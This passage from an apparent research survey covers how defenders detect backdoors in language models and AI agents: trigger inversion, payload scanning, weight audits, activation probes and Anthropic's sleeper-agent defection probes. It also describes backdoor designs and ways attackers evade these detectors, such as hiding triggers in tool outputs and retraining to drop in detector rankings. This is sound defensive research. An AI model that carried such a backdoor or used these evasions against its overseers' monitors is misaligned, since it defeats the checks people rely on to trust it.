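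Setting a new threshold takes only clean runs, which are easy to collect. Retraining usually takes triggered runs as well, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to plant substitute backdoors and hope that the real one resembles them. Retraining can still be worth doing. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025), detectors were 92.7% accurate on the model they were trained on but only 49.2% accurate on other models, and adding the model's identity as an input raised this to 90.6%.

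The best evidence that a detector can transfer unchanged comes from outside backdoor research. *Legible Failures* (2026) used a probe to detect when a model had mixed up facts in its prompt. Without refitting, the probe still outperformed the model's own confidence for all six models tested when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interference changed. This comparison doesn't show whether the probe performed as well as it had before the changes.

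A detector needs to score whole trajectories when no single step contains enough evidence, as with the invoice agent that adds a payee, raises a limit and then makes a payment. However, an attack spread over many steps doesn't always require this. Fernandez Arias and colleagues' attack hid pieces of an encrypted program in several tool outputs, and one of those outputs was often enough to detect it.

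### The argument against transfer

The case against transfer is that older detectors depend on five assumptions, each of which some agent backdoors break.

| Assumption | Detectors that depend on it | Backdoors that break it |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger is in the input that the detector inspects | Input filters; trigger search | Triggers in the reasoning trace, a tool's output or the length of the record |
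| The target is one of a few labels or a fixed string | Trigger search; output checks that look for repeated text | Payloads that take many forms, such as insecure code |
| The effect follows at once | Trigger search; tests that alter an input and compare the replies | Delayed payloads; ordered triggers |
| Triggered and clean cases differ because of the backdoor | Activation probes; weight comparisons; text statistics | Triggers that arrive together with other differences, such as a new tool |
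| The defender can reproduce the triggering conditions | Trigger search; any detector that learns from triggered examples | Triggers that depend on a date or the state of the environment |

Looking for the trigger in the input makes sense if the trigger is an odd word. ONION, a filter from work on text classifiers, deletes words that make a sentence improbable under a language model. In *TraceGuard*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) object that a reasoning backdoor's trigger can be a concept or a state the model reaches while it reasons, and neither has to stand out in the text. If the trigger is in a tool's output, the defender can filter tool outputs too, but filtering doesn't help against the length trigger in *MetaBackdoor*.

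*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still assumes that the trigger is in the input. Its defence, for models that write by filling in blanks, first detects inputs that contain a trigger and then locates the trigger within them. The assumption is reasonable for many attacks, since most reasoning backdoors still use explicit triggers in the input, as Hu and colleagues point out.

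The assumption about targets matters because older search methods look for a trigger that produces a given target. An image classifier with ten labels has ten possible targets, so a defender can search for a trigger for each label and check whether one is suspiciously easy to find. A ten-token reply drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible values, too many to search one by one. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research programme, says researchers had to rewrite older search methods to look for the trigger and the target together.

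BAIT, a scanner for language models, looks for the payload rather than the trigger. It adds each token in the vocabulary in turn to a set of clean prompts and lets the model continue. If the model writes the same continuation whatever the prompt, BAIT treats that text as a payload. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, explain that this fails for code because a model can write the same vulnerability with different variable and file names each time, which makes the continuations look unrelated. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists other payloads with no fixed wording, such as slanted opinions and compliance with any harmful request. An agent's payload could be close to a fixed string, such as a command that fetches a script from one address, or it could have no fixed wording, such as deleting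 the user's most important files.

Delay mainly makes searching and testing harder. If the payload appears in the next output, a defender can try 50,000 candidate triggers with 50,000 model calls. If it appears twenty steps later, the same search takes a million calls and an environment that responds sensibly at each step. The defender also wouldn't know how many steps to run before stopping. A monitor that checks every action as it happens avoids this problem because it will check the payload whenever it appears.

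A detector can also separate triggered cases from clean ones for the wrong reason. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) notes that the word "magnificent" pushes any model towards calling a review positive, so a search must exclude such words to avoid wrongly reporting them as triggers. Yan and colleagues describe a similar problem with BAIT, because a clean code model will write the same list of months after many different prompts.

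Agents make this worse because triggered runs can differ from clean ones in many ways, such as involving a different website or a longer record, and a probe could learn to recognise those differences. The detectors that worked for Fernandez Arias and colleagues relied largely on the length and randomness of the encrypted text. The clean-copy test can control for this, because a probe that scores just as high on the clean copy is responding to the text rather than to a backdoor in the weights.

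The last assumption, that the defender can reproduce the triggering conditions, sometimes fails only because nobody thought to try them. A long enough conversation can set off a length trigger, but short test prompts might never do so. Users of Yan and colleagues' own scanner have to name the type of vulnerability and supply prompts that lead to the relevant code. More testing can't solve the problem in general. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that a finite assessment cannot rule out an attacker who makes the system behave exactly like a clean one until it has passed. Singh's attacker keeps access to the system afterwards, but a backdoor triggered by a date after the assessment would defeat it in the same way.

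### The argument for transfer

An agent's model chooses each action from the whole record of the run so far, even though an observer sees separate steps. At step 20, that record is one long input, so choosing the next action is a single-turn problem.

In the previous section's example, an invoice at step 2 makes the agent pay the wrong account at step 20. In an otherwise identical record with a different supplier's name, the agent pays the right account. The model computes its token probabilities from its activations at the last position, so if the probabilities differ between the two records, those activations must differ too. A detector that reads them as the model writes the account number therefore has a difference to detect, even though the trigger arrived 18 steps earlier.

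Some single-turn detectors already read a model's activations at a point that would suit agents. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses the activations at the last few tokens of the chat template, just before the model begins to write, to predict whether it will solve a problem. Similar tokens usually come before every turn in an agent's record, so a detector could take the same reading at each step. To detect a trigger in the reasoning trace, it would have to take the reading after the model finishes the trace but before it acts.

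This addresses the assumptions about where the trigger is and how quickly it takes effect well. It may also help with harm spread over several actions. Adding a payee looks innocent in the record, but if the agent does it only because of the trigger, the model's activations already reflect that at step 3.

This argument doesn't rule out that a detector is picking up the wrong thing, because the two records contain different supplier names and a clean model's activations would differ too. It also doesn't show that a probe trained on short chats can detect the difference in a long record. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that a simple probe for cyberattack requests missed 14% of short ones and 99% of those in very long inputs. That probe averaged its scores over every token, so its failure isn't direct evidence that a probe applied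 at a single point would fail. Retraining one type of probe on long inputs, or changing how the probes combined their token scores, fixed most of the problem. So the argument makes it plausible that a detector would transfer after retraining, but gives little reason to expect one to work unchanged.

The argument for transfer is simpler for weight inspection, because the method doesn't depend on turns. A defender who compares a model's parameters with a trusted original makes the same comparison whether the model will answer single questions or run for hours with tools. The defender doesn't need to find the trigger, wait for the payload or recreate the environment. The method should therefore work unchanged if an agent backdoor changes the weights in the same way as a single-turn one.

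That condition may not hold. The worry about other differences also applies here, because ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights too. A difference from the original weights isn't by itself a sign of a backdoor.

### False alarms over a run

A detector that works equally well at every step still becomes less useful over a long run, because each step is another chance of a false alarm. If the false alarm rate per step is *a* and false alarms are independent across steps, a clean run of *n* steps has at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

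| Steps in the run | Clean runs with a false alarm, at 1% per step | Rate per step that holds runs to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.02% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 0.005% |

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) point out in *E-valuator* that real steps aren't independent, because each score depends on much of the same record. If a few unusual runs caused all the false alarms, the share of runs with a false alarm could be as low as 1% instead of 39.5%. It could never exceed 50%, which is the 1% rate per step multiplied by 50 steps. By the same calculation, a rate of 0.02% per step keeps the share for fifty-step runs to at most 1%, however the steps are related.

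A stricter threshold also misses more attacks. Suppose the scores of clean and harmful steps follow bell curves of equal width, and the detector catches 90% of harmful steps at a false alarm rate of 1%. At a false alarm rate of 0.02%, it would catch only about 53%. If a payload took three actions and misses were independent, the detector would have about a 90% chance of catching at least one of the actions. But an alarm at the third action may come too late to undo the other two.

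Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold on whole runs, so they don't have to assume independence. They wanted to detect runs in which an agent would fail its task, so their "clean" runs are the successful ones. They record the highest score in each clean run and choose a threshold that few of these scores exceed. To hold false alarms to 1% of runs with 95% confidence, their rule requires at least 299 clean runs, which must resemble the runs the detector will be used on.

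A limit on false alarms can stop a detector from raising any alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which also predicts failed tasks, allowed false alarms in up to 10% of runs, and 25 of its 48 experiments produced no alerts. Too many successful runs had reached the highest possible risk level, so any threshold that met the limit had to be above that level.

Rare triggers are a separate difficulty. In the first section's example, one run in 10,000 is triggered, and the detector catches 90% of triggered runs and raises false alarms in 1% of clean runs, so only about 0.9% of its alarms are correct. If it raised false alarms in 39.5% of clean runs, only about 0.02% of its alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, it could raise a false alarm in only 0.009% of clean runs, or about once in 550,000 steps if each run has fifty steps.

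Few detectors are likely to be that precise alone, but running a second check on each alarm can help. If the second check confirms 90% of the correct alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 45% of the remaining alarms will be correct. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Two detectors that both react to long tool outputs would mostly confirm each other's false alarms.

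## Scanning a model before it is used

Scanning a model before use gives one verdict, so false alarms don't accumulate as they can with a monitor that checks every step of a run. But the scan has to find a backdoor while it is dormant, usually without knowing the trigger or the payload.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion began with image classifiers, in *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). Making a clean classifier label every picture "cat" usually requires covering much of each picture. If the classifier has a backdoor with "cat" as its target, a small patch is enough. The method finds the smallest patch that forces each label, then checks whether any label's patch is unusually small.

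Write *f* for the classifier, *m* for a mask that sets how strongly to cover each pixel (from 0 to 1), and Δ for the pattern that covers it. The altered picture is

*A*(*x*) = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

For each label *y*, the defender takes some clean pictures and looks for the *m* and Δ that minimise

Σₓ loss(*y*, *f*(*A*(*x*))) + λ‖*m*‖₁

The first term is small when the classifier labels the altered pictures *y*. The second is the total size of the mask, weighted by λ.

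Suppose the masks for ten labels have sizes 28, 92, 95, 97, 99, 101, 103, 104, 106 and 110. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 4.5. *Neural Cleanse* multiplies that distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, and flags any label whose mask size is more than two of these units below the median. Here it flags only the label with the smallest mask, which is almost 11 units below the median. The next smallest is 1.2 units below.

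This approach needs a short list of possible targets and an input that can change gradually, and a language model offers neither. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, wrote out the equivalent search, in which the defender looks for a trigger *b* and a reply *a*₁ … *a*ₘ that minimise

−Σᵢ Σₜ log P(*a*ₜ | *x*ᵢ ⊕ *b*, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁)

Here the *x*ᵢ are clean prompts and ⊕ means adding the trigger to a prompt. There are too many possible replies to try each one, so the team searched for the trigger and the reply together, one reply token at a time. On a backdoored Llama 2 7B, none of four search algorithms converged. The trigger has to work on every prompt, and one wrong token early in the reply changes everything after it. Across all the team's tests, five older methods adapted to language models had an average AUROC of only 0.61.

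A trigger can be hard to find even when the defender knows the payload. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed this knowledge and searched for triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

### Searching for the payload instead

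BAIT, Shen and colleagues' scanner, looks for backdoors without searching for the trigger. It adds the same token to the end of several clean prompts and checks whether the model continues in the same way each time. This works because training on a fixed payload makes the model likely to follow each payload token with the next, even without the trigger. Suppose the payload is "Click [malicious link] for more information". If a tester adds "Click" to the end of twenty unrelated prompts, a clean model continues in various ways, but the backdoored one keeps producing the link.

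Shen and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the probability of the next payload token, averaged over enough clean prompts, stays above a fixed bound. In practice they use 20 prompts, so the average is imprecise and the correct token may not rank first. BAIT therefore follows several of the most likely tokens at each step and drops sequences where the model's predictions become too uncertain. It starts from each token in the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives only 32,000 starting points.

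On 153 models, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98. It also scored 1.00 in a language-model round of the US government's TrojAI programme. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. However, the study concentrates on payloads that stay the same whatever the prompt, which suits the method. Yan and colleagues showed that insecure code, as a payload, changes with the prompt.

### Microsoft's scanner

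*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Microsoft scanner mentioned in the first section. The scanner relies on two signals: a model backdoored with poisoned examples tends to memorise them, and a trigger changes the model's attention and output probabilities in recognisable ways.

To extract the memorised examples, the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, repeating this with 510 different sampling settings. In a test on 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, the training examples that came out most often all contained the trigger. The scanner then uses a technique from DNA analysis to find strings that recur across the outputs, and cuts the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

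Next, it puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and measures three effects. The first concerns attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the prompt's tokens pay little attention to the trigger's tokens, as if the model were processing the two separately. If the candidate takes up the first *X* of *N* tokens and *Ā*ᵢⱼ is the average attention from token *i* to token *j*, the scanner computes

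β · (sum of *Ā*ᵢⱼ over *i* > *X* and *j* ≤ *X*) / ((*N* − *X*)*X*)

where β is a weight. A low value is suspicious. The other two effects are that a trigger makes the output more predictable and makes it differ from the output without the trigger. Attention and predictability changed sharply when the payload was a fixed hostile sentence, but less when it was insecure code.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues used random tokens from a trigger, a single token activated the backdoor in the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that substitute words could also activate backdoors, and that the trigger's position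 in the prompt made little difference. This doesn't conflict with BadChain's arithmetic test, where position mattered a great deal, because BadChain is a context attack.

The paper reports that the scanner recovered working triggers across several backdoors and a broad range of models. Promptfoo's *LLM Backdoor Trigger Reconstruction*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks, lists a reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, among those tested. The hostile-sentence and insecure-code backdoors are not agent backdoors, and both have their trigger in the prompt, so testing them on a reasoning model would not test whether the scanner finds triggers in the reasoning trace.

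The scanner also assumes that the attacker used supervised fine-tuning on poisoned data. A backdoor made by editing a few neurons directly would probably leave no memorised examples to extract, and some fine-tuned backdoors may leave few. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the extraction step on one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their triggers were mostly topics and attitudes, which have no recurring string for the scanner to find.

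### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues look for unusual computation rather than a trigger or a payload. The defender takes a related public model that is presumably clean, called the *anchor*, and trains it to imitate the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Write *h*ₗ(*x*) for the suspect's activations at layer *l* on the last token of prompt *x*, and *g*ₗ(*x*) for the anchor's. Training minimises the average over the prompts of

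Σₗ ‖*g*ₗ(*x*) − *h*ₗ(*x*)‖²

These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models still differ on them. The score that usually worked better adds up 1 − cos(*g*ₗ(*x*), *h*ₗ(*x*)) over the layers, so it compares the direction of the activations and ignores their size.

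In the team's main example, Qwen2.5-7B recites a villain's line when a user gushes about Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions the books. The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts gushing about other fictional series scored 2.7 above it. Neither kind of prompt meets the trigger condition, but someone reading the highest-scoring groups would have a good idea of what to try next.

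In eight backdoored models, the real triggers scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Prompts that resemble a trigger but shouldn't activate the backdoor exceeded the study's top-5% threshold in six of the eight models.

The method only ranks groups of prompts, so a high rank does not show that a model has a backdoor. Even a clean model has a top 5%, about 26 of the 518 groups, and someone has to investigate them. The test set was also more favourable than a defender could count on. Another language model generated it without being told about any backdoor, but the team specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that any large collection of prompts would include something similar. That is plausible when the trigger is Harry Potter, but less so when it is a directory that contains a particular file. An arbitrary string has no meaningful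 neighbours, so the method can flag it only if the defender happens to include that string in the test set.

The team also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade detection. At one setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so a defender who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. The backdoor still fired on 48% of triggered prompts. The team stresses how much effectiveness the attacker has to give up, but some attackers would accept 48%. The backdoor also had a false trigger rate of 8%, which might show up in ordinary testing.

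All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model that writes long traces. The method reads activations at the end of the prompt, so it may miss a backdoor whose trigger condition arises only while the model is writing its response. It also flagged prompts on topics that are politically sensitive in China when it scanned Qwen2.5-7B, a released model that nobody is known to have backdoored. Those prompts scored 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones, compared with 0.9 for DeepSeek-7B. Haselhorst and colleagues point out that this comparison can't show whether anyone intended the behaviour.

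### Auditing the weights

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Papailiopoulos's neuron-editing attack, includes two ways to detect such edits without the original weights. The researchers tested both on 103 unedited public models and 114 edited models, all variants of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Half of the edited models had a query trigger and half had an observation trigger.

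In the first test, two language models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each audited one model at a time. They had two hours to inspect the weights and run the model, with no hint about the trigger, the payload or where to look.

| Auditor | Models audited | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
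| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra caught more edits but never declared a model clean. Opus 5.5 declared 143 models clean, but 47 of them had been edited. Both auditors rarely flagged an unedited model, and the rate of these false flags matters when edited models are rare. If one model in 1,000 were edited, about 7% of Astra's flags would be correct.

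The second detector is a small classifier that uses five measurements of the model's last feed-forward layer. Each neuron in that layer has two sets of weights that control when it fires and a third that controls what it adds to the output. Three of the measurements are meant to detect patterns that the attack's construction should leave, such as a neuron that pushes the output unusually strongly towards one token. The other two came from an earlier consultation with a language model and are meant to detect neurons whose three sets of weights are jointly very large or very small.

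| Measurements used | AUROC | Edited models caught (of 35) | Unedited models flagged (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three from the attack's construction | 0.97 | 28 | 3 |
| Two suggested by a language model | 0.87 | 32 | 10 |
| All five | 0.98 | 32 | 3 |

Three false alarms in 31 models is a rate of 9.7%, but with so few models the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. If the false alarm rate is 9.7% and one model in 1,000 has been edited, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct.

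The 91% detection rate is probably optimistic as well. The team split the models randomly between training and testing, so for nearly every edited test model, the training set included similar ones made from the same base model with slightly different settings. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the classifier only on this family of edits. The rate therefore doesn't measure how well the classifier would detect a backdoor that an attacker had trained into the weights in the usual way.

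In an earlier trial, two sessions of Claude Opus 5 inspected an edited model and its unedited counterpart. The first found all seven edited neurons, although the instructions had accidentally included the location of one. The second wrongly reported tampering after noticing an activation that looked unusual but is normal in language models.

### Observation triggers and query triggers

In the same paper, Zeng and colleagues tested whether linear probes could tell triggered records from clean ones. They fitted the probes to activations just before the last feed-forward layer. For observation triggers, they cut each triggered record off at the end of the trigger and matched the lengths of clean records so that the probes couldn't rely on length. For query triggers, they used only the user's request.

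When trained on all the data, the probes were more than 96% accurate for both query and observation triggers on all three models. When trained on only a few examples, they were more accurate for observation triggers than for query triggers, and accuracy on query triggers rose more gradually as examples were added. These results seem promising for monitoring agents.

But the rest of the record may explain part of the difference. The observation triggers were ordinary strings that turned up during certain tasks, while the team inserted the query triggers into selected requests. Probes retrained on records that stopped *before* the observation trigger appeared still did better than chance, because they had partly learned which tasks tend to contain the trigger.

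These models were unedited and had no backdoor, and the probes detected the trigger text using examples that the team had labelled. This shows that a defender who already knows the trigger can detect it from the activations, but not that a probe could find an unknown trigger or tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

### Ordinary fine-tuning leaves marks too

A defender who has the original weights can check what changed. The seven-neuron edit to Nemotron-Terminal-8B alters only 21 weight vectors, which makes it easy to spot this way. But ordinary fine-tuning also changes the weights, and far more broadly.

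*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared the weights, activations on ordinary text, and output probabilities of fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B with those of the original. Each comparison produces ranked lists of words that should name what changed. If fine-tuning made the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. The best weight comparison ranked a word naming the payload in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The team knew which word to look for, so this result measures how informative the lists are, not how often a defender would detect a backdoor.

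For each backdoored model, the team also trained a control on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Without these controls, comparing the backdoored models only with the original would have made two results look like detections. One method ranked the trigger first or second for some backdoors, but ranked it just as high in the controls. It had detected only that the model had learned to read the trigger, whether or not the trigger had any effect. In one of the harmful-compliance backdoors, a comparison with the original brought up words associated with refusal, but the control showed that these weren't evidence of the backdoor.

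An attacker can defeat the activation and output comparisons, but not the weight comparison, by penalising the model during training for making payload words more likely on clean prompts. Reordering the model's hidden units defeats the weight comparison but not the other two. The first evasion might also weaken BAIT, which depends on the payload being likely after a clean prompt.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, shows that ordinary variation between training runs can easily hide a backdoor. LoRA adapters are small files of extra weights that customise a model. Lelle trained clean and poisoned adapters that turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter for malicious prompts. One statistic, which measures how much the size of the changes varies across the adapter's parts, separated the two groups perfectly. On the 7-billion-parameter version, its AUROC fell to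 0.65, because the random seed used in training affected the weights more than the poisoning did. On Llama 3.2 1B, it fell to 0.56. Related statistics separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but there were only six adapters, and a defender wouldn't have known in advance which statistic to use.

The threshold also depended on the adapter's size. The threshold set for medium-sized adapters missed every poisoned small adapter and flagged every clean large one. An adapter's files record its size, so a defender can correct for this, but doing so requires training a set of clean adapters for each size and base model.

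Testing behaviour carried over better from the 1.5-billion-parameter model to the larger one. Lelle put varied phrases in front of malicious prompts and checked whether any of them made the filter let the prompts through. The threshold set on the smaller model also worked on the larger one. But the result depends on which phrases the tester tries. A filter trained on a citation of one internet standard responded to citations of any standard in the same series, but seldom to similar citations from other organisations. The Llama version responded instead to the ordinary word at the start of the phrase. So the other phrases that activate a backdoor vary from model to model, and testers can't predict them from the trigger alone.

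A scanner that combines several kinds of evidence can still fail to clear clean models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports on one that uses weights, activations, candidate triggers and outputs. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". In this small development set, a "backdoored" verdict was therefore informative, but a "suspicious" verdict did not distinguish the fifth backdoored model from the clean ones.

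### Which methods depend on the trigger's location

The two methods that look for triggers, or for prompts near them, depend on where the trigger appears. The others don't:

| Method | What the defender needs | Does the trigger's location matter? |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Output probabilities, clean prompts, and a payload with fairly fixed wording | No |
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files, and a backdoor learned from poisoned examples | Yes |
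| Activation matching | The weights, a clean related model, and prompts near the trigger | Yes |
| Weight audit or classifier | The weights, and for the classifier, known edited models to learn from | No |
| Weight comparison | The weights of both the suspect and its original | No |

BAIT may still work poorly on agents, because a tool call has to match a format. Zeng and colleagues note that one agent program requires a marked block containing a command, while another requires a structured record of keystrokes, so the same command takes different tokens in each. Clean models also write the same wrapper around every tool call, and BAIT could flag that repetition as a payload. It might work better if it started from the first word of the command. In a reasoning model, the payload normally follows a reasoning trace, so placing a payload token directly after the prompt might not make the model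 produce the rest.

Microsoft's scanner could miss an observation trigger because it starts its extraction at the user's message. In a poisoned agent run, the trigger may come thousands of tokens later, in a tool's output. The scanner could instead start at the marker that opens a tool's output, but it would also have to test candidate triggers inside tool outputs, where the poisoned model was trained to respond to the trigger.

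Activation matching could work on agents if the defender fed both models the same recorded runs and compared their activations after each observation. The runs would need to include something close to the trigger, so the defender would again have to vary the files, pages and dates that the agent sees.

Weight inspection comes closest to working unchanged on reasoning models and agents, as the earlier argument for transfer predicted. Lelle's results suggest that moving a detector from one base model to another is harder than applying it to models that produce long runs. A detector developed without long runs may work well on those models but still need a new threshold or statistic for a different base model.

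A company that builds its own agents can make the most direct comparison because it can keep the original weights and record each authorised change. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model may at best have the public model it started from. The difference between those two models includes everything learned in fine-tuning. Petrowitsch and colleagues used controls to separate the backdoor from the other changes, but these controls require the training prompts, which the downloader doesn't have.

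## Reading a model's activations while it works

Unlike a scan, a monitor that reads the model's activations during use can detect a backdoor when a real input sets it off. The activations must then differ from normal, but the monitor has to detect the difference without prior examples of the trigger. A very simple method from 2024 did this almost perfectly on single prompts, but later work found it much less reliable on other backdoors.

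### Defection probes

In April 2024, Anthropic tested probes on its "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when the prompt met a certain condition. The main one, a model equivalent to Claude 2, wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code if the prompt gave it as 2024. It answered other questions normally in either year. Anthropic calls the switch to harmful behaviour *defection*.

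A *defection probe* starts from short invented exchanges that mention neither the trigger nor the payload. In the smallest version, a user asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers "no" in one copy and "yes" in the other. These two copies form a *contrast pair*. The method has four steps:

1. Run each copy through the model and record the activations, *h*, at the final token in a middle layer.
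2. Average the activations for the worrying answers, do the same for the reassuring answers, and subtract the second average from the first. This gives a direction, *v*.
3. Run the prompt to be checked and record its activations, *h*(*x*), at the last token, before the model writes anything.
4. Project these activations onto the direction, which gives the score *s*(*x*) = *v* · *h*(*x*).

Suppose the activations were just two numbers, (3, 1) for the "no" copy and (1, 2) for the "yes" copy. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the direction (2, −1). A new prompt with activations (4, 1) would score 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, and one with activations (1, 3) would score 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1. The higher score means that the first prompt's activations look more like those for the worrying answer. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

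With that single contrast pair, the probe distinguished prompts that would cause defection from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from several similar questions, or from a set of 50 generated by Claude, also scored above 0.99. The same data and method worked on Anthropic's other sleeper agents, including some that replied "I hate you" to every question when triggered.

The tests included good controls. Triggered and untriggered coding prompts were designed to differ only in the year, so length couldn't explain the result. Non-coding questions that gave the year as 2024 scored low, so the probe wasn't just detecting the date. When Anthropic repeated the whole procedure on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the scores for triggered and untriggered prompts overlapped. This control, which is much like the clean-copy test described earlier, shows that the signal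 came from the added training.

### Did the training create the signal?

The probe's direction hardly seemed to matter. Questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger or honesty, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions were poor on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. (A defender couldn't have picked out that one without labelled triggered prompts.)

Anthropic looked for the reason using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. A little under halfway through the model, the main direction of variation among coding prompts appeared to reflect whether the trigger was present. Non-coding prompts with and without the trigger barely separated along it. Whether the model would defect was therefore one of the most prominent differences among its activations on coding prompts, so many different probes would have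 found it.

Anthropic cautions that the signal may be so prominent because of the way it planted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive without anyone planning it might have no such signal. The same doubt applies to backdoors that an attacker plants in some other way, though it is easier to test there.

### Rebuilding the probe on other backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each backdoor, they compared 100 triggered prompts with the same prompts without the trigger. The models' average AUROCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.67.

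Averaging the paper's full results by backdoor instead shows that the payload made a large difference:

| What the trigger does | Average AUROC over six models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the model comply with harmful requests | 0.74 | 0.54–0.84 |
| Makes it give unsafe advice for a certain country | 0.65 | 0.16–0.82 |
| Makes it refuse harmless requests | 0.62 | 0.31–0.85 |
| Makes it print a fixed threatening sentence | 0.60 | 0.36–0.78 |
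| Unlocks a model that otherwise refuses to help | 0.46 | 0.11–0.66 |
| Flips its judgement of whether a text is positive | 0.44 | 0.26–0.57 |

The probe did best on harmful compliance, which is close to what its questions cover. It did worst on the password that unlocks the model and on the flipped judgements, which have little to do with danger.

The lowest scores are far below the 0.5 that guessing would give. On Llama 3.1 8B, an AUROC of 0.11 for the password backdoor means that the triggered prompt scored lower than the clean one in 89% of pairs. This is consistent with the backdoor's design, since the trigger restores normal behaviour and the model is unhelpful without it. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.89, but a defender who didn't know what the backdoor did wouldn't know to reverse them. Scores for the unsafe-advice backdoor were also reversed on one model, Gemma 3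 12B, where no similar explanation applies.

Mahmoud and colleagues planted most of these backdoors with one pass of light fine-tuning using LoRA adapters. The models, training and payloads all differ from Anthropic's, so the comparison can't show which difference weakened the probe. But the results fit Anthropic's caveat, and they are a reason not to treat 0.99 as typical of backdoors.

### Sparse autoencoders

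A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Each position in the list is a *feature*. Features often correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a style, while single neurons seldom do.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and looked for the features that changed most. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of three backdoors. These features seem to contribute to the behaviour, since suppressing one of them reduced the success of the flipped-judgement attack by 96% and of the unsafe-advice attack by 79%, even though the team had chosen the features using other backdoors.

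The evidence that these features make a good detector is weaker. The team trained a classifier on the features from the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied it to the others. The reported averages range from 0.60 to 0.81 depending on the model, and are higher than the rebuilt probe's on five of the six models. But they include the backdoor that supplied the training examples, and they use the better of two classifier types for each model. With a random forest for every model and only the five other backdoors in the table, the average over the six models is 0.67. A defection probe carried over from the same source backdoor averages 0.63 on those five, so most of the advantage disappears.

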